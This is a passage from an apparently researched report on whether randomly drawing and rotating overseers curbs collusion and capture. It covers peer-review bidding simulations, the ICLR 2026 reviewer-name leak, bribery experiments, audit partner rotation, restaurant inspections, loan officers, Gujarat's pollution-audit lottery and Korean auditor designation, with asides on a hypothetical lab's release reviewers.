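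Random assignment makes it much harder for colluders to find a workable rule for when to give up on a partner. Xing and Brian simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers. Under the usual assignment method, a strategy that combined several ways of getting the paper and avoiding detection succeeded 67.3% of the time. A faithful partner would miss three times in a row only 3.5% of the time, so Ben can reasonably give up after three misses. A capped lottery reduced the success rate to 31.1% while keeping 96.8% of the similarity for honest reviewers. A faithful partner would then miss six times in a row 11% of the time. The model assumes that colluders accept a risk of at most 10%, so Ben has to wait for a seventh miss. But in the model, a partner does better by cheating and never bidding if Ben tolerates six or more misses.

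This second effect is a reason to announce the ceiling but keep the result of the draw secret. Unless colluders know that a missed assignment could easily be bad luck, they will keep treating it as evidence of cheating.

But the conclusion depends on small differences. If Ben were willing to accept a 16% risk of abandoning a faithful partner, he could give up after five misses and the partnership would work again. The model also relies on assumptions about how much colluders value an accepted paper, how severely conferences punish them and how likely they are to deal with each other again, and no one has measured any of these. Colleagues who trust each other don't need to check each other's bids, so for them the lottery would only reduce the chance of being assigned the paper.

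Xing and Brian also tested a rule that prevents two authors from reviewing each other's papers. It barely affected the combined strategy, which still succeeded 66.5% of the time. The rule applies only within a single conference, so Ann can review Ben's paper at one conference and he can return the favour at the next.

### Nobody has measured a fall in collusion

All the success rates above come from simulations or from guarantees built into the algorithms. No published study appears to have shown that collusion fell after a real conference introduced a lottery. Jecmen and colleagues say this can't be measured, because nobody knows which reviewers were manipulating their assignments.

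Researchers who try to detect collusion have the same problem. In *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026) had no confirmed cases to test their method on, so they added invented collusion to data from real conferences. In Xing and Brian's simulation, where the researchers knew who was colluding, the best of four detection methods still missed more than half of the colluders.

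A conference's overall statistics are unlikely to reveal the problem either. When 5% of the simulated reviewers used the combined strategy, 70 honest papers lost their places to colluders' papers, but the average quality of accepted papers hardly changed. Most of the papers involved were close to the acceptance borderline, so the colluders' papers were usually about as good as the ones they replaced.

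The lottery could supply some of the missing evidence. When two reviewers bid for each other's papers, the lottery might give each a 50% chance of getting the one they want. Organisers could check whether such papers were accepted more often when the suspected partner won the draw than when the partner lost. The difference would show how much harm suspicious bidders do when they succeed, and so roughly how much harm the lottery prevents when it blocks them. It wouldn't show whether the lottery discourages anyone from trying.

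### What happened when the reviewers' names leaked

All these methods act before or during the draw, so they don't stop reviewers and authors from making a deal afterwards. Conferences keep reviewers' names secret to prevent such deals. In November 2025, that secrecy failed at ICLR 2026, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

According to ICLR (2025), the conference's organisers learned on the morning of 27 November that a bug in OpenReview was exposing the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (who read the reviews and recommend a decision). OpenReview fixed the bug about an hour later, but someone had already copied the details of more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference's total, and was circulating them online. The next morning, the organisers found that a commenter had publicly named the reviewers of 600 papers.

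The organisers then learned of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers, and found that outsiders had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. The secrecy had been meant to prevent all of this. ICLR later wrote in a retrospective that reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores. Some people may have known about the bug since 11 November, so the organisers couldn't assume that reviews written before the public leak were safe.

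The organisers considered starting again with new reviewers and area chairs, but decided that this would create too much work and disrupt other conferences. Instead, they stopped further changes to the reviews and restored the text and scores from before the authors and reviewers began their discussion. They also gave every paper a new area chair, so that attackers would no longer know whom to influence. They finished all this within 37 hours of hearing about the bug.

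The original reviewers kept their papers even though their names were known, but they could no longer change their verdicts, so bribes and threats could no longer affect the reviews. Someone could still punish a reviewer for a negative review. New people whose names hadn't leaked took over the decisions. ICLR hasn't said whether it chose them at random, but the most important protection was that attackers didn't know who they were.

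Restoring the old reviews also erased changes that honest reviewers had made after hearing from the authors. The new area chairs had to read the discussion and judge how it would have ended. ICLR gave them more time, encouraged them to discuss difficult cases in groups of three, and let them ask for a lighter workload. It also banned the person who had spread the names, and it rejected the papers of community members it caught harassing reviewers or colluding.

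ICLR's retrospective reports that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in earlier years, and presents this as a sign that the response worked. The similarity does suggest that the new area chairs didn't make wildly different decisions. But Xing and Brian's simulation shows that dozens of papers can change places without visibly affecting a conference's overall results, so this comparison can't rule out some successful manipulation.

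The same bug did much less damage at ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for conferences on language technology. According to its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025), nearly all reviewers had finished their work when the leak happened, so only a few very late reviews could have been influenced.

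## Does replacing overseers regularly keep them honest?

The colluding reviewers in Xing and Brian's simulation kept their promises because they expected to deal with each other again. Bribery often works the same way. Someone who pays a bribe can't go to court if the official takes the money and does nothing, so each side relies on the other wanting another deal. Rotation limits how long the two can keep dealing with each other.

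Rotation might also improve oversight where nobody offers bribes. A new overseer may look more carefully because nothing is familiar. An overseer who expects a successor to review the files has a reason not to hide bad news. A company whose overseer keeps changing has little time to learn what each one always checks and tends to ignore. Researchers have looked for these effects in bribery games and in the work of auditors, restaurant inspectors and bank loan officers.

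### Bribes between strangers

In 1998, Germany's federal government ordered regular rotation of staff in posts vulnerable to corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) gives some reasons to doubt that rotation would prevent corruption. Cities had bribed members of the International Olympic Committee even though they needed their votes only once. In laboratory games, people often repay a stranger's trust even when they have nothing further to gain.

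Abbink tested the idea in a bribery game with 54 people, mostly students, at the University of Bonn. Half played firms and half played officials, although the instructions used neutral words and never mentioned bribery. In each of 30 rounds, a firm could offer its official between 1 and 9 talers, the game's currency. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers even if the official refused. If the official accepted, the firm paid the bribe and the official received three times that amount. The official then chose between an honest decision and one that helped the firm but took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. A bribe of 6 talers could lead to these results:

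| | Firm earns | Official earns | Others lose in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bribe, honest decision | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Bribe of 6, harmful decision | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Bribe of 6, honest decision | 28 | 54 | 0 |

An official who accepts a bribe earns most in that round by still deciding honestly. If the briber is a stranger, only a sense of obligation prevents this. With a regular partner, breaking the deal gains the official 6 talers once but may end a series of bribes worth 12 talers a round. Each accepted bribe also carries a 0.3% chance that both players lose all their earnings and drop out, or about 9% over 30 bribes.

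Abbink matched firms and officials at random in every round and compared the results with 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment with the same game and software. Random matching reduced the average offer from 2.93 talers to 1.65, counting rounds without an offer as zero. Officials made the harmful decision in 14.3% of rounds, compared with 43.3% in fixed pairs. They refused bribes about as often as officials in fixed pairs, but those who received offers were less likely to return the favour.

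Abbink's staff rotation experiment rematched people at random in every round, which is closer to drawing a new overseer for each case. When a post changes hands every three years, people have much more time to build trust, so the experiment probably overstates the effect of ordinary rotation.

The experiment also separates the effect of ending relationships from the effect of secrecy. Firms could always send a bribe to their assigned official, so random matching didn't make that official harder to reach, but bribery still fell sharply. If the invented lab announced its randomly drawn reviewers too early, it would lose the protection of secrecy but might keep some of the benefit of ending relationships.

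### When firms keep offering bribes

In later experiments, rotation affected officials more consistently than firms. Bühren's *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (2020) found that officials in both countries returned fewer favours when they dealt with strangers. German firms seemed to expect this and offered fewer and smaller bribes, but Chinese firms did not significantly change their behaviour.

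*Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour if they took a bribe, so firms had less reason to fear that an official would keep the money and do nothing. Rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. An institution that judged rotation by counting attempted bribes could therefore wrongly conclude that rotation had failed.

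Some overseers are themselves checked by another overseer. *Improving Truthful Reporting of Polluting Firms by Rotating Inspectors* (Shen, Betz and colleagues, 2020) used a three-player game based on emissions trading, in which a firm can save money by reporting less pollution than it produced. The firm could bribe a verifier to confirm a false report, and an official then decided whether to check it. *Can staff-rotation of verifiers and local regulators improve truthful reporting* (Shen, Betz and Ortmann, 2014) lists the payoffs. A check cost the official 18 units, but an official who exposed a false report received the amount the firm had tried to save. The firm and the verifier then earned nothing for the rest of that part of the game.

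Rotating both the verifier and the official made firms' reports and verifiers' statements significantly more truthful, but rotating only one of them did not, possibly because a firm with one familiar partner can still learn how far that person will cooperate. Officials did not check significantly more or less under any arrangement. The invented lab should therefore be cautious about relying on new reviewers for each release if the same manager always supervises them.

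The effect of rotation on real bribery is harder to measure. Abbink points out that corruption is hidden, and that governments usually act after a scandal, when officials are being more careful anyway. *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement* finds that the share of rotated officials in a Chinese province had little effect on its anti-corruption enforcement between 1998 and 2013. But enforcement is a poor measure of corruption. A province may punish few officials because few are corrupt or because nobody is investigating them.

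### Five years with the same auditor

Company audits provide better evidence from outside the laboratory, because errors in published accounts are sometimes discovered later. The accounting firm partner who leads an audit may grow close to the managers whose accounts the firm is checking. American rules let a partner lead a listed company's audit for five years in a row, then bar them from the role for the next five.

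*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) used confidential data from the regulator that inspects American auditors. The data covered more than 3,300 companies from 2008 to 2014 and included 3,852 changes of audit partner. Audit quality can't be observed directly, so the study used several indirect measures. One was the size of a company's accruals, the part of its reported profit that doesn't correspond to cash received or paid. Accruals depend partly on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will pay their bills, so unusually large ones can be a sign of manipulation. The study also looked at restatements (later corrections to published accounts), auditors' warnings about weak financial controls, and faults that inspectors found in the audits.

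Quality stayed about the same throughout a partner's term on almost every measure. The exception was restatements, which companies announced more often in the first two years after a change of partner, perhaps because the new partner found old mistakes. The study was large enough to detect a yearly change in accruals of 0.07% of a company's assets, or $700,000 for a company with $1 billion in assets.

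Rotation may still be useful. The five-year limit applied to every company in the study, so Gipper and colleagues couldn't observe what happens when a partner stays for ten years. Some evidence comes from Australia before it introduced a limit in 2004. *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality* (Biswas, Carey and Fu, 2025) reports Carey and Simnett's finding that quality declined there when partners stayed for more than seven years, specifically at smaller accounting firms. A five-year limit may be short enough to prevent that decline.

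Biswas and colleagues also describe a study of Chinese companies by Lennox, Wu and Zhang, who found clearer benefits from rotation. They used government records of audit adjustments, the corrections auditors make to a company's draft accounts. Adjustments were more frequent in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. This pattern suggests that new partners looked more carefully and that departing partners preferred to correct errors themselves rather than let a successor find them.

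The choice of measure may explain part of the difference between the two countries. Adjustments show corrections made during the audit, whereas restatements show only errors that remained after it and were later discovered. American auditors also face strict inspections and a high risk of lawsuits, which may keep them careful whether or not they are about to be replaced. And American accounting firms do a lot of extra work to keep a change of partner from affecting the audit.

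### What a handover costs

Gipper and colleagues found that the accounting firm spent more hours on the audit and charged less for it in a new partner's first year. Fees then rose and hours fell over the rest of the partner's term. The new partner had to learn about the company being audited, and that company could use the change to bargain for a lower price.

At large companies, the learning seems to start earlier. Partners as a group worked more hours in the year before a handover, even though the departing lead partner worked fewer. The new lead partner's hours didn't jump the following year. This fits a practice called shadowing, in which the next partner works alongside the current one before taking over. Biswas and colleagues cite interviews in which 20 American partners described such arrangements to Dodgson and others at five of the largest accounting firms.

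Shadowing preserves knowledge, but it also introduces the company to its next overseer long before that person takes over. Anyone who wants to influence the newcomer has a year to do it, and the newcomer may adopt the old partner's assumptions along with the useful information. An institution that draws its overseers on the day of the decision avoids this problem but has to teach them about the case some other way. If permanent staff brief them, those staff gain the kind of influence Bagg fears.

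Biswas and colleagues report that American audit partners told Daugherty and others they needed up to three years to understand a new client fully. A reviewer who serves for one case would never gain that understanding.

Biswas and colleagues examined 25,756 yearly observations of Australian companies from 2004 to 2023. Only 17% of the changes of audit partner happened because of the five-year limit, while 55% happened earlier within the same accounting firm and 28% happened because the company switched firms. When the accounting firm stayed the same, the quality of accruals didn't change after a new partner arrived, whether or not the change was compulsory. When the company switched firms, the quality of accruals was no better in the first year but improved over the next four. They had no Australian data on restatements, so they could not check whether other measures of quality followed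 the same pattern.

The delay would make sense if a new firm needs time to learn. But companies choose when to switch, and one that replaces its auditor may be reforming its finances in other ways. In the American data, new firms were more likely to warn of weak financial controls, but inspectors were also more likely to find faults in their audits. The new firms may have noticed problems that the old ones had missed, but also made mistakes because they didn't know the companies well.

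Studies of partners also have a selection problem. About 38% of the American partner changes within the same firm happened before the five-year limit. Early changes without an obvious cause, such as retirement or promotion, were more likely after a restatement or a critical inspection. Because a bad audit can lead to a change of partner, comparing audits before and after every change is misleading. In both countries, companies also chose and paid their accounting firms, and replacing one partner with a colleague leaves the firm dependent on the company.

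### Why new restaurant inspectors find more

The benefits of a newcomer are much clearer in Florida's restaurant inspections. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, analysed 426,831 inspections by 358 inspectors from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors visiting a restaurant for the first time reported an average of 9.36 violations, 27% more than the 7.38 reported by returning inspectors. The number fell sharply on an inspector's second visit, changed little on later visits, and jumped again when a new inspector arrived.

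Jin and Lee tested whether the state was sending new inspectors to dirtier restaurants. They looked at changes that came about because inspectors in the area retired or were hired, which no single restaurant could control. New inspectors still found more violations.

Jin and Lee also reject capture as an explanation, though they argue against it rather than test for it directly. Bribery seems hardly worthwhile, since only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine and the average fine was $861, an expected loss of about $14 per inspection. A separate office also set the fines, and restaurants could appeal. Jin and Lee add that a restaurant willing to bribe would do so on the first visit, but this is less convincing, because Abbink's firms bribed more when they expected to meet the same official again. An inspector could also become lenient out of friendliness, but most of the drop came after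 a single visit, which leaves very little time for a friendship to form.

Jin and Lee propose two other explanations. One is that inspectors pay less attention once they know a restaurant. On the first visit they check everything, and on the next they focus on the places where they found problems before. The other is that restaurants adapt to their inspector's habits. If the usual inspector cares about clean bathrooms and seldom measures food temperatures, the restaurant will scrub its bathrooms and neglect its fridges. A new inspector who does measure temperatures will then find many violations.

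To separate these explanations, Jin and Lee estimated how strict each inspector was across all the restaurants they visited. If restaurants adapt to their inspectors, a new inspector who is much stricter than the previous one should catch them unprepared. For critical violations, an inspector who was 65% stricter than the last one found only 1.9% more violations than they would have if the restaurant had known who was coming. A second category, risk factors, showed no clear effect, and the effect for non-critical violations was in the opposite direction.

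After this adjustment, new inspectors still reported 13% to 18% more violations than inspectors making a second visit. Jin and Lee attribute the remaining gap mainly to attention. Restaurants might also adapt to an inspector's preferences within each category, so Jin and Lee examined four common violations separately. New inspectors found 4% to 17% more of each. Jin and Lee say both explanations matter, but their estimates support attention much more strongly.

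In a simulation where the state assigned inspectors at random within each district, more than 80% of inspections were first visits, compared with 27% in reality, and inspectors reported 11% to 18% more violations, depending on the category. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest one would produce an increase 12 to 17 times as large. Choosing and training inspectors could therefore matter far more than assigning them at random, although the strictest inspector isn't necessarily the most accurate.

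Inspectors usually work close to home, so random assignment would also mean more travel, and each could do fewer inspections. It would not restore attention that fades over a whole career. Inspectors who had done no more than 30 inspections reported 18% to 27% more violations than experienced ones, even after allowing for whether they were new to the restaurant.

### What a successor might discover

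An overseer may not report a problem they notice, especially if the report would reveal their own mistake. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied this at a large bank in Argentina. Each loan officer managed the bank's lending to several firms and gave each firm a monthly risk rating from 1 (safest) to 5 (riskiest). A worse rating suggested that the officer had managed the loan badly. The bank recommended moving each borrower to a different officer after three years.

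At the end of an officer's second year with a borrower, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, once Hertzberg and colleagues controlled for other banks' ratings of the same firms. By the end of the third year, when a change of officer was likely, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default. The officers had apparently withheld bad news until they thought a successor might find it.

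Two checks support this interpretation. The ratings also improved among officers who ended up keeping their borrowers, so the expectation of being replaced was enough. A second set of ratings, which a computer calculated from the borrowers' repayment history and financial statements, didn't change in the same way.

The officers' careers help explain their behaviour. Officers who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed 15% fewer firms. If a successor exposed the bad news instead, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as large. A successor who reported it within six months of taking over suffered no harm. The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were established, didn't change their reporting when rotation approached.

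Rotation had the opposite effect at a state-owned bank in India, which also moved its loan officers after about three years. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, examined the bank's one-year crop loans to farmers. Loans from the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones. The figure was 18% for loans from the last three months and 22% for loans from the last month.

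The farmers had no accounts or tax records, so officers had to judge for themselves who was honest and likely to repay. If a loan went bad after the officer had left, the bank couldn't tell whether that officer had chosen the borrower carelessly or the successor had made too little effort to collect, so neither officer had much reason to work hard.

Loans that officers expected to hand over did worse even when the officers stayed longer than planned and kept them. This suggests that the officers had been careless when they made the loans, and that the defaults were not caused only by the handover itself, for example by breaking up a good relationship between officer and farmer. Near the end of their terms, officers were less likely to lend to farmers who had defaulted before. A successor could easily look up an earlier default, so the fear of discovery still restrained officers when there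 was a record to check.

Safety reviews contain both kinds of information. A reviewer at the invented lab might approve a model because it passed a particular test, which a later reviewer can repeat, or because the lab's staff seemed careful, a judgement nobody can check afterwards.

### Which effects would survive a new draw for every case?

Of the ways rotation might keep overseers honest, fear of what a successor will find has the best evidence from a real workplace. The Argentine officers changed their reports before anyone replaced them, and the Chinese audit partners seem to have done something similar. Several experiments consistently show that rotation disrupts bribery, at least for officials' behaviour, but this evidence comes almost entirely from laboratories. Fresh attention made a substantial difference in Florida but little in American audits, perhaps because a new audit partner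 inherits a team and its files. The idea that rotation works by stopping people from learning an overseer's habits has the least support.

Drawing new reviewers for every case should prevent long relationships and keep attention fresh, but it could weaken reviewers' fear of being found out by a successor. A loan officer has years of work at the bank to lose, while a reviewer who serves once may never hear about the case again. To preserve that fear, the lab would have to keep the evidence behind each approval, have later panels re-examine some earlier decisions, and let a reviewer's record affect whether they stay in the pool.

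## What changes when the audited no longer choose their auditor?

Rotating audit partners still leaves the accounting firm dependent on the company that hires it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that removed this dependence from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Audits that cost less than the tests

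In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to send the state's Pollution Control Board an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm had to visit in three seasons, measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report the results.

As safeguards, the scheme required each audit team to include members with degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, audit at most 15 plants a year, and renew its certificate every two years. The board could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

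Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but the visits and laboratory tests at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently weren't doing all the tests.

To find out how wrong the reports were, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the readings at the same points in a sample of plants. About 85% of the auditors' readings were within the legal limits, compared with only 56% of the engineers' readings. The gap implies that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. For dust from boiler chimneys, 7% of the auditors' readings were above the limit, compared with 59% of the engineers'.

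Almost three quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. An auditor who invents a figure has good reason to choose one in that range, because a narrow pass looks plausible and attracts little attention. Plants knew when an auditor was coming but not when the engineers were, so some may have run their filters only for the audit, but that is a poor explanation for why so many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

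The three-year limit didn't keep these auditors honest. A plant that had to replace its auditor could pick another lenient one, and an auditor known for leniency could find work at other plants. Departing auditors in Gujarat also had much less to fear from their successors than the Argentine loan officers did, because the plant chose the next auditor, while in Argentina the bank chose the next loan officer.

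### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants and changed their audits in 2009 and 2010. The other plants' audits stayed the same.

The researchers made four changes. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and leave a small profit, from a pool raised for the study. The college engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

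A 20% chance of a recheck at each plant becomes a stronger threat as an auditor invents readings at more plants. An auditor who did this at one plant would escape a recheck 80% of the time, but one who did it at ten would escape only 11% of the time, if each plant's chance was independent of the others'.

By the end of the second year, the share of readings that falsely showed compliance was 23 percentage points, or about 80%, lower under the new system. About a third of the plants hadn't filed a report that year. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for differences between the plants that filed and those that didn't, the difference was 19 points. Some cheating probably continued, since 39% of the auditors' dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

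The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

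The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's electricity made up less than 10% of the board's actions when it found pollution below 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% when it found pollution above ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed the behaviour of plants that the regulator was likely to punish.

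Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They warn that the results might fade over a longer period, for example if the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

### The same auditors under both systems

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms were assigned to some plants and hired by others. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two groups and found that the firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them.

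This is strong evidence that the new system didn't merely attract more honest firms. It also makes it unlikely that more money alone made firms more honest, since they could have spent it on better tests at all their plants. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the engineers' reading from the auditor's, points in the same direction, but it uses far fewer readings and its result could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

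### How much of this was the lottery?

The experiment can't show what each part of the new system did on its own, because every plant under that system got the whole package. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately.

There is some separate evidence for two of the parts, accuracy pay and rechecks. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at the assigned plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, although something else may have changed at the start of that year. Late in the experiment, the engineers also rechecked some plants under the old system, which auditors hadn't expected. Audit firms that had recently had a plant rechecked then reported more accurately at plants under that system. There is no similar evidence for random assignment or the fixed fee.

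Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, rechecks would be a weak deterrent, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. An assigned auditor who earned too little to pay for the tests might still invent the readings. If nobody rechecked the readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee, skip the tests and take a bribe.

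The lottery also served a different purpose in Gujarat than it would at the invented lab, where the reviewers' names stay secret until the day of the decision. A plant in Gujarat knew who its auditor was and arranged the visits in advance, so it had plenty of time to offer a bribe. But it could no longer hire a lenient auditor and dismiss a strict one. A regulator could achieve this without a lottery by choosing every auditor itself. The lottery adds protection against a corrupt official, who could otherwise sell plants the auditors they wanted.

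### Gujarat kept the lottery but not the rechecks

The Pollution Control Board's leaders approved random assignment, a fixed fee and on-site rechecks in 2012, but they also needed the High Court's approval, which came only in 2015. J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, announced in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that the new guidelines required random assignment and double-checking. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software has assigned auditors across the state since March 2015, so neither officials nor auditors can decide who audits which plant.

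The rechecks had still not begun four years later. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a report by the organisation that helped fund the experiment, found that officials were examining the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. The officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors may have used their influence.

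| | Old system | Experiment | Statewide since 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A lottery | A lottery run by software |
| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | The study, at a flat rate | The plant, at a fixed rate |
| Repeat measurements | Very few | A random 20% | None by 2019 |
| Extra pay for accuracy | No | In the second year | Not among the approved changes |

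The board was still allotting auditors "through randomization" in April 2020, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020). But nobody had measured the separate effect of random assignment, and Gujarat had left out another part of the package that had some evidence of its own. No published study appears to have checked whether the auditors stayed honest. That would be hard to do without repeat measurements, which exposed the original false reports.

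Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but had no system of outside auditors to reform, and neither had adopted one by 2019. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require a "random assignment method" for matching auditors to projects. The rules leave the fees to later guidelines. They also list audits assigned by a project's owner among an auditor's duties, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment.

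Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies will be able to hire auditors to check their compliance. The rules forbid auditors to have other financial ties to the companies they audit, but don't address the conflict of interest that the audit fee can create. State pollution boards may struggle to act on the auditors' findings, since almost half of the boards' 11,562 posts were vacant in March 2025. At the end of 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still selecting an agency to run the scheme.

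### South Korea appoints auditors by formula

South Korea offers a closer test of what happens when a regulator assigns auditors without the other changes made in Gujarat. Under a rule introduced in 2019, a company chooses its own auditor for six consecutive years, and then the regulator appoints one for the next three (Kim and Kim, *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*).

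The regulator assigns auditors by rank, not by lot. It ranks companies by their assets and audit firms by a score based mainly on the number and experience of their accountants. The largest company goes to the firm with the highest score, if that firm is eligible to audit it. The firm's score then falls, which gives other firms a turn.

In a simplified version, each audit firm's points are divided by one plus the number of companies it has already received. If one firm has 300 points and another has 200, the first firm gets the largest company and its score drops to 150. The second firm gets the next company and drops to 100, so the first firm gets the third. Anyone who knew all the scores could predict these matches. The company can't choose its auditor, but it still knows who the auditor is, and the two then have three years to get to know each other.

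A Korean company also still pays its appointed auditor. The researchers fixed the fee in Gujarat's experiment, but a Korean company has to negotiate it and can't go elsewhere if the price is too high. Designation has brought higher fees and longer audits, according to *Audit Quality under Periodic Auditor Designation* (2025). Companies have complained about the cost and about having to explain their business to an auditor they didn't choose. But the longer hours may be worth paying for, because the same study found the clearest improvements where auditors put in more effort.

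### Did the Korean audits get better?

Before 2019, Korean regulators appointed auditors only for some companies and in some years. In *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021) compared those companies' audits in years with and without an appointed auditor. They found no improvement in accruals, audit hours, auditors' warnings or companies' tendency to barely meet their profit targets. They conclude that letting companies hire and fire their auditors may be less of a threat than people assume. But if regulators appointed auditors mainly when companies were in trouble, the accounts might have looked worse in those years even with better auditors.

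The 2019 rule applies to companies based on how long they have chosen their own auditors, so this problem should be smaller. Kim and Kim found that designation was associated with better financial reporting. Their main measure was earnings smoothing, the practice of evening out reported profits from year to year, which can hide bad years. *Audit Quality under Periodic Auditor Designation* also found an improvement compared with both the same companies' earlier audits and companies that kept their own auditors.

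*Three-Year Audit Quality under Periodic Designation* (2025), by contrast, studied listed companies from 2017 to 2022 and found that audit quality fell on average after the regulator appointed the auditor. Quality improved only at companies whose previous auditor had served for six years or more.

That exception matters because the six-year rule applies after six years of free choice, even if the company has changed auditors in that time. A company that switched auditors after four years would have had the new one for only two when the regulator stepped in. It would lose an auditor who had only recently learned the business, and the regulator would have no long relationship to break up. The study recommends appointing auditors only for companies that have kept the same one for at least six years.

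These results could mean that designation works mainly as a form of rotation. *Audit Quality under Periodic Auditor Designation* offers some support for this, finding that companies with appointed auditors did no better, on average, than companies whose freely chosen auditors had served for the same length of time. A new auditor chosen by the company might therefore have done just as well.

The study's results after designation ended are harder to interpret. Audit quality fell when companies chose their own auditors again. These auditors were new too, which suggests that having a new auditor doesn't by itself explain the higher quality under designation. But quality at these companies was no different from quality at companies that had changed auditors for other reasons, so the fall may only reflect the disruption of changing auditors.

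The Korean studies had to infer audit quality from published accounts, whereas engineers in Gujarat could check a report by measuring the same chimney again. The studies may therefore have missed improvements that don't show up in accruals or smoothed profits. Even so, if taking away the company's choice of auditor had been enough to cut false reports by anything like the 80% seen in Gujarat, the studies would probably all have found that audits improved.

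### Why the United States didn't assign credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the company that issues the debt usually chooses and pays the agency. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

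After many highly rated mortgage investments failed in the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted to limit issuers' choice of rating agency. Senator Al Franken's amendment, which passed in May 2010, would have created a board to assign an agency for the first rating of each complex investment of this kind. The board could have used a lottery or a rota, and could have considered agencies' past accuracy. Issuers could still have paid for further ratings from agencies they preferred.

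The amendment was dropped in negotiations with the House of Representatives. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea and introduce an assignment system unless it found a better alternative. The commission's staff published a report in 2012 that didn't endorse any one system. The commission held a public discussion in 2013 but never introduced an assignment system.

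Opponents had argued that investors would treat an assigned rating as a government endorsement, and that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve. The board could have answered the second objection by sending more work to agencies with accurate records, much as Gujarat's researchers paid accurate auditors more. But the engineers in Gujarat could check a reading within a couple of weeks, whereas a borrower can take years to default and show that a rating was wrong.

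## How can outsiders check that the draw was fair?

Software now matches auditors to plants in Gujarat, so officials can no longer choose who audits which plant. But people still run the software and decide which auditors are on its list. A lottery gives these people some of the power once held by whoever chose the overseer. If the invented lab held its draw in private and then announced three names, nobody outside could tell whether the names had been chosen at random.

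### Choosing a judge by choosing a courthouse

Most of the 94 federal district courts in the United States assign cases to judges at random. Some draw the judge only from the local division where the plaintiff filed the case, and some divisions have only one judge. Anderson and Gugliuzza (2024) explain in *The Judicial Conference and Its Random Assignment “Policy”* that this allows litigants to "judge shop", or choose their own judge. If a district had 11 judges and drew from all of them, a plaintiff would have a 9% chance of getting a particular one. In a single-judge division the chance is 100%, even though nobody has tampered with the draw.

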